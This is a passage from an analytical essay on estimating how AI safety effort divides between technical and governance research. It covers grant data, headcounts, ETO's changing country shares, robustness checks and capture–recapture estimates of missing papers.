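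In a March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, compared with 1,100 in the 2025 headcount. The large gap suggests that the two estimates count different groups.

### Dividing grants by area

Many funders publish their grants, so effort can also be estimated from spending, but funders often don't record whether a grant is for technical or governance research. Open Philanthropy, for years the field's largest funder, listed grants for a project on export controls for AI chips, improvements to a mathematics benchmark and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative ($5.4 million) under the same heading, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". To split the funding, a researcher has to read the grants and classify each one.

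Some grants cover more than one area. The research organisation FAR.AI works on robustness, interpretability and red-teaming, and also runs events for researchers and policymakers. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, describes funding for the whole organisation. An analyst could divide the money among areas by staff time or assign it all to the largest programme, and the two methods might give quite different results.

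Public grant lists are also incomplete. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the database of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) understates its AI grants, omitting one of $160 million and another of more than $70 million to Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving said it had committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Fieldbuilding means training, events and other support for a research community, and can serve both technical and governance researchers.

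A history of AI safety published in 2026 attempts to divide funding between technical and governance work. Its compiler recorded 323 events between 2005 and mid-2026, including grants, and tagged each with a year, an organisation and a research area. For 2023, it lists $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. But Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety that year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another large funder, gave $42.3 million. The figures in the ratio therefore cover at most about half of the money from these two funders.

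### The 37-fold gap for interpretability

The same history compares each area's grants with its papers on arXiv. Its most striking result is that interpretability had about 37 times as much scientific attention as its recorded grants would predict. The calculation is:

gap = papers in the area / (grants to the area × average papers per dollar)

A gap of 1 means that an area has as many papers per dollar as the average area. Interpretability papers rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, but the area's recorded grants came to only $1.04 million. Governance, by contrast, had more money than expected from its number of papers.

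Interpretability's recorded grants total just $1.04 million, so modest omissions could account for the whole gap. Interpretability would match the average if its grants were 37 times as large, or about $38 million. The missing $37 million would be 5% of the $764 million in grants that the history records.

That money could be in several places. About $84 million of the recorded grants have no specific safety area. The $144 million from SFF appears to consist of six annual totals, so any interpretability grants within it would not be listed separately. The history also includes only 79 grants across all funders and years. According to Manifund, SFF recommended 88 grants in 2025 alone, and one Coefficient Giving fund lists 189 for the same year.

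The record can miss most of a funder's spending in an area. One example is evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how they behave. The history lists one Open Philanthropy grant for evaluations, worth $1.5 million. A separate review of Open Philanthropy's database found $28 million in technical safety grants for 2024 and classed 68% of it, about $19 million, as evaluations or benchmarks. The two sources may define evaluations differently, but that is unlikely to explain a more than tenfold difference.

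Estimates of effort also depend on which area each organization is assigned to. The history puts the UK government's £100 million AI taskforce under fieldbuilding. The 2025 headcount lists the taskforce's successor, the AI Security Institute, under evaluations, with 50 technical staff. Moving the £100 million to evaluations would more than double the $97 million recorded there.

Grants are also only one source of money. The interpretability company Goodfire raised $50 million from investors, which the history reports separately because investors expect a return. If the average stayed the same, adding this investment would reduce the gap from 37 to about 0.75, putting money slightly ahead of papers. Companies such as Anthropic pay for their own interpretability research, and universities pay for some through salaries and general research funding.

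The headcount confirms that $1.04 million is far too low an estimate of total spending. It lists 122 people at organisations whose main area is interpretability, including all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff. Excluding Anthropic leaves 82 people, and dividing $1.04 million among them gives about $13,000 each for the whole period. *Funding* (2026), a directory of AI safety funders, lists a Schmidt Sciences call for interpretability proposals that offers up to $1 million, so a single new grant could nearly double the total.

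So the 37-fold figure mostly reflects funding that is missing from the data. Interpretability may well get less grant money than other areas with as many papers, but we can't tell from this comparison how much less. For governance, papers are more likely to be missing. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to found CSET, which publishes much of its work as reports on its own website. An arXiv search would miss most of those reports, along with articles in law reviews, so governance would seem to produce few papers for its funding even if its researchers published a great deal.

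### What a share of papers can stand for

The available measures give very different ratios of technical to governance work.

| Measure | Technical to governance |
|---|---|
| Papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Nearly 90 to 1 |
| Papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | About 11 to 1 |
| Technical staff and staff at non-technical research organisations, 2025 | 3.9 to 1 |
| All technical and non-technical staff, 2025 | 1.3 to 1 |
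| Recorded grants, 2023 | 1.3 to 1 |

The last two rows match, but this only weakly supports either one. They cover different years, and they are not independent because grants pay many of the staff on the list. Both also focus on organisations and funders that describe their work as AI safety.

At 11 to 1, governance makes up about 8% of the papers, and a funder who took this as its share of effort might conclude that governance was badly neglected. The funder could reach the opposite conclusion from the headcount, where 44% of the staff are non-technical, even though many of those people are campaigners or officials.

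A subfield's share of papers measures its share of published output in the sources counted. That is useful for learning what those sources publish or how much literature a reviewer would have to read. It can indicate the subfield's share of effort only if papers take similar effort across subfields, and nobody has shown that for AI safety.

Researchers could estimate effort by surveying authors from a random sample of technical and governance papers. They could ask how many months each author spent on the paper, what the computing cost and when the work began. They would also need to ask how much of each author's research never led to a public paper. The survey would miss people who publish nothing, so researchers would also need staff lists from companies, think tanks and government bodies.

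## Testing whether an estimated split is robust

An estimated split is robust if it stays about the same when someone repeats the count with other reasonable choices of database, search terms, definition and counting rule. Hardly anyone has repeated a count of AI safety research. The main exception is ETO, which in effect repeats its count each time it updates the tables in its Research Almanac, a website on research trends. The Almanac divides safety research by country, not subfield, but its updates show how far a published share can move between counts.

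### ETO's successive editions

The American share of AI safety articles was 40% in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (April 2024) and 21% in ETO's 2026 table. China's share was 12% in both.

| Edition | Years covered | Safety articles | American share | Chinese share | American articles per Chinese article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 3.3 |
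| December 2024 | 2017–2022 | 31,270 | 36% | 12% | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 1.7 |

An article counts towards a country if at least one author works at an organisation there, so an article with American and Chinese authors counts towards both. Dividing the 11,829 American articles by 21% gives the estimated 2026 total.

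The two 2024 editions cover the same years, so the fall in the American share from 40% to 36% can't reflect a change in who did the research. The number of American articles fell from about 12,000 to 11,170 while the total rose slightly. The data or its processing had changed within eight months.

The American share of AI research as a whole was steadier over the same years, going from 18% in ETO's 2024 post on the subject to 17% in ETO's December table. It fell by one point and the safety share by four, but the safety share was more than twice as large to begin with. In proportion, the American share fell by about 11% in safety research and about 6% in AI research as a whole. Because of rounding, the 6% figure could be anywhere from zero to 11%.

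Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, ETO changed both the period and the data. According to *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, ETO built its own software to match authors to organisations and countries. This added more than 3.5 million country affiliations, but some publication counts fell because the software also corrected wrong affiliations. ETO also removed Web of Science from its corpus, which reduced the number of publications by about 7%.

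The counts help separate the effect of the new period from that of the new data. The 2025 edition implies about 13,500 American articles (30% of 45,000), but the 2026 edition has only 11,829. The new period drops 2018 and adds 2024. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so it was almost certainly higher in 2024 than in 2018, and the change of period should have raised the count. The fall must therefore come from the new data.

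The new period explains some of the fall in the American share, because research grew faster elsewhere (by 365% in China, for example). If the American count had stayed at 13,500, it would have been 24% of the new total. So the new period can account for at most six points of the nine-point fall from 30% to 21%, assuming the data changes had little effect on the total.

Other figures in the Almanac changed similarly. Carnegie Mellon University had 675 safety articles in the December 2024 edition and 646 in the 2026 edition, although the total had grown by almost 80%. The American share of the most cited tenth of articles fell from 58% to 44% and then to 30%. In its 2025 post, ETO said this share had dropped a couple of percentage points relative to the European share, and that the change might not be meaningful. But the figures in ETO's two posts show a much bigger change, from 58% American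 and 15% European to 44% and 17%. ETO may have compared against a revised version of the earlier figures.

China's share stayed at 12%, though one might expect it to have risen, since only India grew faster among the ten countries with the most articles. Real growth and lost affiliations may have cancelled out, so the constant share isn't necessarily a sign of good data. Missing country data is a problem for every national share, because an article with no known country still counts in the total. According to ETO's documentation, 28% of the organisations in its corpus have no country recorded.

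ETO says that the loss of Web of Science was fairly uniform across regions and fields and had no notable effect on aggregate figures. If so, the new affiliation software is the more likely cause of the lower American count. But ETO's statement is about a corpus of 280 million articles, of which about one in 5,000 is safety research, so a loss concentrated in governance journals would be far too small to notice in the aggregate figures. If the loss removed 5% of technical articles and 15% of governance articles, the ratio of technical to governance articles would rise by 12%.

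These editions can't show how stable the technical, social and governance split is, because ETO's safety label has no subfields and errors in authors' affiliations affect countries far more than subjects. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the split. ETO's figures show that a share can fall by almost half in about two years without changing the ranking. The United States was first and China second in every edition.

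### A test for the split

Someone who has counted technical and governance papers could test the result in five steps:

1. Repeat both searches in a second database that gets its records in a different way.
2. Run a narrower and a broader query for each subfield, and check each query's recall against a list of known papers.
3. Move borderline topics from one subfield to the other, or out of the field.
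4. Change the rule for counting papers that fit both subfields.
5. Report the lowest and highest ratios along with the main estimate, and say which choices produced them.

Published data are already enough to try the third step. Roytburg and Miller's collection is almost evenly divided between safety and ethics, and it can't show which side is larger because the result depends on how the mixed papers are counted. Ethics leads slightly if they are left out. Counting them all as safety puts safety ahead by 54.1% to 45.9%, and counting them all as ethics puts ethics ahead by 55.4% to 44.6%.

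The 2026 study of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS gives a different result. It counts 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm. These are technical experiments, but companies and regulators use them to decide whether a model is safe to release, so they could arguably count as governance.

| What counts as governance | Governance papers | All other safety papers | Ratio |
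|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and governance | 26 | 2,302 | 89 to 1 |
| Also strategy and forecasting | 34 | 2,294 | 67 to 1 |
| Also dangerous-capability evaluations | 89 | 2,239 | 25 to 1 |

Reclassifying two small categories in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* as governance raises the governance share from 1.1% to 3.8%, but the technical share is still much larger.

A test could also move topics that ETO's definition leaves out, such as research agendas and studies of the AI safety field itself. The rule on agendas would exclude Allan Dafoe's "AI Governance: A Research Agenda", one of the best-known works on the subject. ETO also told its annotators to exclude articles whose subject or argument was unclear, and a test could include them instead.

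The estimated split depends on how papers that belong to two subfields are counted, as a paper on auditing AI systems might. For most of its subjects, ETO counts an article towards each of the three subjects that fit it best, which it calls a liberal standard. Suppose 850 papers are only technical, 50 are only about governance and 100 are both. Counting the shared papers once in each subfield gives a technical-to-governance ratio of 950 to 150, or 6.3 to 1. Splitting each shared paper equally gives 9 to 1, and treating them all as technical gives 19 to 1.

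Changing one choice at a time shows which choice affects the ratio most, but it can miss combinations that have a larger effect. With two databases, three queries, three definitions and two counting rules, there are 36 possible ratios, and a computer can calculate all of them once the papers are labelled. It is best to choose the 36 before seeing any results, because otherwise it is easy to drop the versions that give an inconvenient answer. The resulting range is not a confidence interval, because all 36 counts may omit the same think-tank reports.

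Researchers also need to save the records they retrieve and note the date. *What has preclinical systematic review ever done for us?*, an article on reviewing animal research, warns that databases change their contents and indexing without publicly documenting it, so a later search may not reproduce an earlier one. Without the saved records, researchers can't tell whether a different result comes from the new query or from a change in the database.

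### Using ETO's open labels

ETO's safety labels for OpenAlex would make much of this test easier. Two research teams could start from the same papers and sort them into technical, social and governance research using different rules, so any difference in their results would come from the sorting. The labels are in an overlay that ETO updates every month. According to the CSET download page, they apply to English-language works published after 2009.

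They could start by sorting a random sample of 1,000 labelled safety papers. If 8% of all the labelled safety papers are about governance, the sample would give that share to within about 1.7 percentage points, not counting errors in the labels. Repeating this with a version of the overlay from a year later would test whether the split stays the same when the underlying data change, which the Almanac doesn't test.

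A governance count shouldn't rely on the safety label alone, since ETO's definition excludes most policy research. A team could also search for governance work among all the papers under the overlay's broader AI label and compare the result with the share among safety papers. The AI label will still miss some law articles, and the team would still need a source other than OpenAlex for the first step of the test.

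### Estimating what both databases miss

Running a search in two databases also gives an estimate of how many papers neither of them found. The method is called capture–recapture, because ecologists used it to count animals by marking the ones they caught and seeing how many turned up in a second catch. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* notes that epidemiologists often use it to check how complete a disease register is, and applies it to literature searches. The formula is:

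estimated total = first count × second count / overlap

Suppose one database has 300 governance papers, another has 200, and 120 are in both. The second database contains 120 of the first one's 300 papers, or 40%. If its 200 papers are also 40% of all governance papers, the total is 500. Together the two databases hold 380 different papers, so about 120 are missing from both.

The table does the same for technical papers. All the numbers are invented.

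| | Technical | Governance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First database | 4,000 | 300 | 13.3 to 1 |
| Second database | 3,000 | 200 | 15 to 1 |
| In both | 2,500 | 120 | |
| Estimated total | 4,800 | 500 | 9.6 to 1 |

Both databases cover technical research better than governance research, so both overstate the ratio of technical to governance papers. Their similar results therefore don't show that the true ratio is about 14 to 1. The small overlap between their governance papers suggests that both databases miss many others.

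Khabsa and Giles (2014) used this method on Google Scholar and Microsoft Academic Search, a predecessor of Microsoft Academic, in *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*. They couldn't download either database, so they chose 150 well-cited papers, ten from each of 15 fields, and collected the papers that cited them. Google Scholar returned 86,870 citations and Microsoft returned 41,778. Of the citations in Google Scholar, 41.8% were also in Microsoft. Microsoft had about 47.8 million documents in English, so the estimated total was 47.8 million / 0.418, or 114 million.

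(*About the size of Google Scholar* (2014) describes the 0.418 as a Jaccard index, which is the overlap divided by the number of different papers in the two sources combined. The formula needs the overlap divided by the number of papers in one source, which is how Khabsa and Giles define it.)

They also estimated the total number of documents in each field. Dividing Microsoft's count by that total gives a coverage of 51% in computer science, 32% in social science and 26% in the arts and humanities. Coverage of computer science was thus 1.6 times that of social science and twice that of the arts and humanities. The data are from 2013 and the database no longer exists, but these ratios are close to those that Martín-Martín and colleagues found for later databases.

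### Why the method usually underestimates

The formula assumes that being in one database makes a paper no more likely to be in the other, which is rarely true of citation databases. Khabsa and Giles call their estimate of 114 million documents a lower bound because a document that one search engine has found is more likely than average to be in another.

Journal lists show how large the error can be. *The Journal Coverage of Web of Science, Scopus and Dimensions* (2020) found 13,610 journals in Web of Science and 39,758 in Scopus, with 13,489 in both. The formula gives a total of 13,610 × 39,758 / 13,489, or about 40,100 journals, but Dimensions alone had about 74,000. Web of Science and Scopus both select established journals that meet similar standards, so Scopus had 99% of the journals in Web of Science but at most 54% of all journals.

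The same thing happens with papers. In the citation study by Martín-Martín and colleagues, Web of Science contained about 52% of all known citations and 73% of those in Microsoft Academic. Dividing 52% by 0.73 gives an estimated total of only 71% of the known citations, although Google Scholar alone contained 88% of them.

The method fails completely if one database is a source for the other. OpenAlex is one of the five sources of ETO's merged corpus, so nearly every OpenAlex paper should also be in the corpus. The overlap is then about the same as the OpenAlex count, so the two cancel out and the estimated total is roughly the size of ETO's corpus. This would suggest that almost no papers were missing, even if many were.

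The method also cannot detect papers that had no chance of getting into either database. In the invented example, suppose there are another 500 governance papers, all reports that neither database accepts. The estimate would still be 500 when the true number is 1,000, and the ratio of technical to governance papers would be estimated at 9.6 to 1 instead of 4.8 to 1. The correction helps, but it leaves out the grey literature that is probably most important for governance.

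Some errors raise the estimate instead. If the researcher fails to recognise 20 of the 120 shared papers because their titles differ slightly, the overlap falls to 100 and the estimated total rises from 500 to 600. Khabsa and Giles therefore accepted titles that were similar but not identical, then checked more than 4,000 pairs by hand. Irrelevant records also raise the estimate if each database returns different ones. So can using databases that specialise in different subjects, such as law and computer science, because they may share few papers.

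The best pair is two sources that collect papers independently, such as a citation database and a set of law school reading lists. Using several pairs shows roughly how much the result depends on the choice of pair. For governance research, the safest approach is to treat the highest estimate from well-matched lists as a minimum.

### How unequal the errors would have to be

Suppose a search finds ten technical papers for each governance paper. If precision is the same for both subfields, the counting identity from the start gives:

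true ratio = 10 / (coverage ratio × recall ratio)

Each ratio on the right is the rate for technical research divided by the rate for governance research. Nobody has measured these rates for AI safety, but the studies described so far give a plausible range for each.

The lowest coverage factor is 0.59, from comparing computing with law in Web of Science. Highly cited papers in Scopus give 1.07, and the works that cite them give 1.5 for computer science against social science. Computer science against the humanities gives about 2.0. The highest factor, 2.6, comes from comparing journals in the natural and social sciences in Web of Science. Some of these factors already reflect papers missing because of their language, so multiplying by a separate language factor would partly count the same loss twice.

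Recall is 1.14 times as high for safety as for ethics in Roytburg and Miller's keyword test, and 1.37 times as high for language models as for chips in Aiken and colleagues' test. Neither test compares technical with governance research, so these ratios are only an indication of how much recall can differ between subjects.

| Coverage ratio | Recall ratio | Combined | True ratio | Governance share |
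|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1 | 0.59 | 17 to 1 | 6% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 8.2 to 1 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 1.14 | 1.71 | 5.8 to 1 | 15% |
| 2.0 | 1.37 | 2.74 | 3.6 to 1 | 22% |
| 2.6 | 1.37 | 3.56 | 2.8 to 1 | 26% |

Technical research stays ahead in every row. The ranking would reverse only if the combined figure exceeded 10, almost three times the highest value in the table. That would happen if, for example, coverage and recall were each 80% for technical papers and just under 25% for governance papers.

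A poor enough query could nearly erase a 10-to-1 lead. The titles of the six policy works that Juric and colleagues cited might suggest that their governance search found only one paper in six. If so, and if a technical search found 80%, the recall ratio would be 4.8. Multiplying that by a coverage ratio of 2.0 gives 9.6, so a count of 10 to 1 would mean that the two subfields were almost equal. Six titles are far too few to establish that recall was this low (the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 56%), but a ranking based on a couple of exact phrases is unsafe even at 10 to 1.

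Grey literature could also narrow the gap. Suppose that half of all governance research is in reports that the database doesn't hold, and that the coverage ratios above apply to the other half. If no technical research is missing for this reason, the combined figure doubles. The last row of the table would then give 1.4 to 1, with technical research still ahead. Counting forum posts would raise the ratio again, because technical researchers write many of them.

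The exact share is much less robust than the ranking. Governance's share ranges from 6% to 26% across the table, although every row uses the same search results. To report the 9% as accurate to within two percentage points, a researcher would need to show that the combined figure was between about 0.76 and 1.25. The figure is outside that range in four of the six rows.

A close ranking is no more robust than a share. The narrow lead of safety over ethics that Silva and Oduro found for 2025 would disappear if coverage and recall together were 6% better for safety than for ethics.

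Researchers could narrow the range most easily by collecting more known papers. With 60 known governance papers and a recall of 45%, the confidence interval extends almost 30% either side of the estimate, which is more than the total error allowed for an answer accurate to two percentage points. With about 200 papers, it would extend 15% either side.
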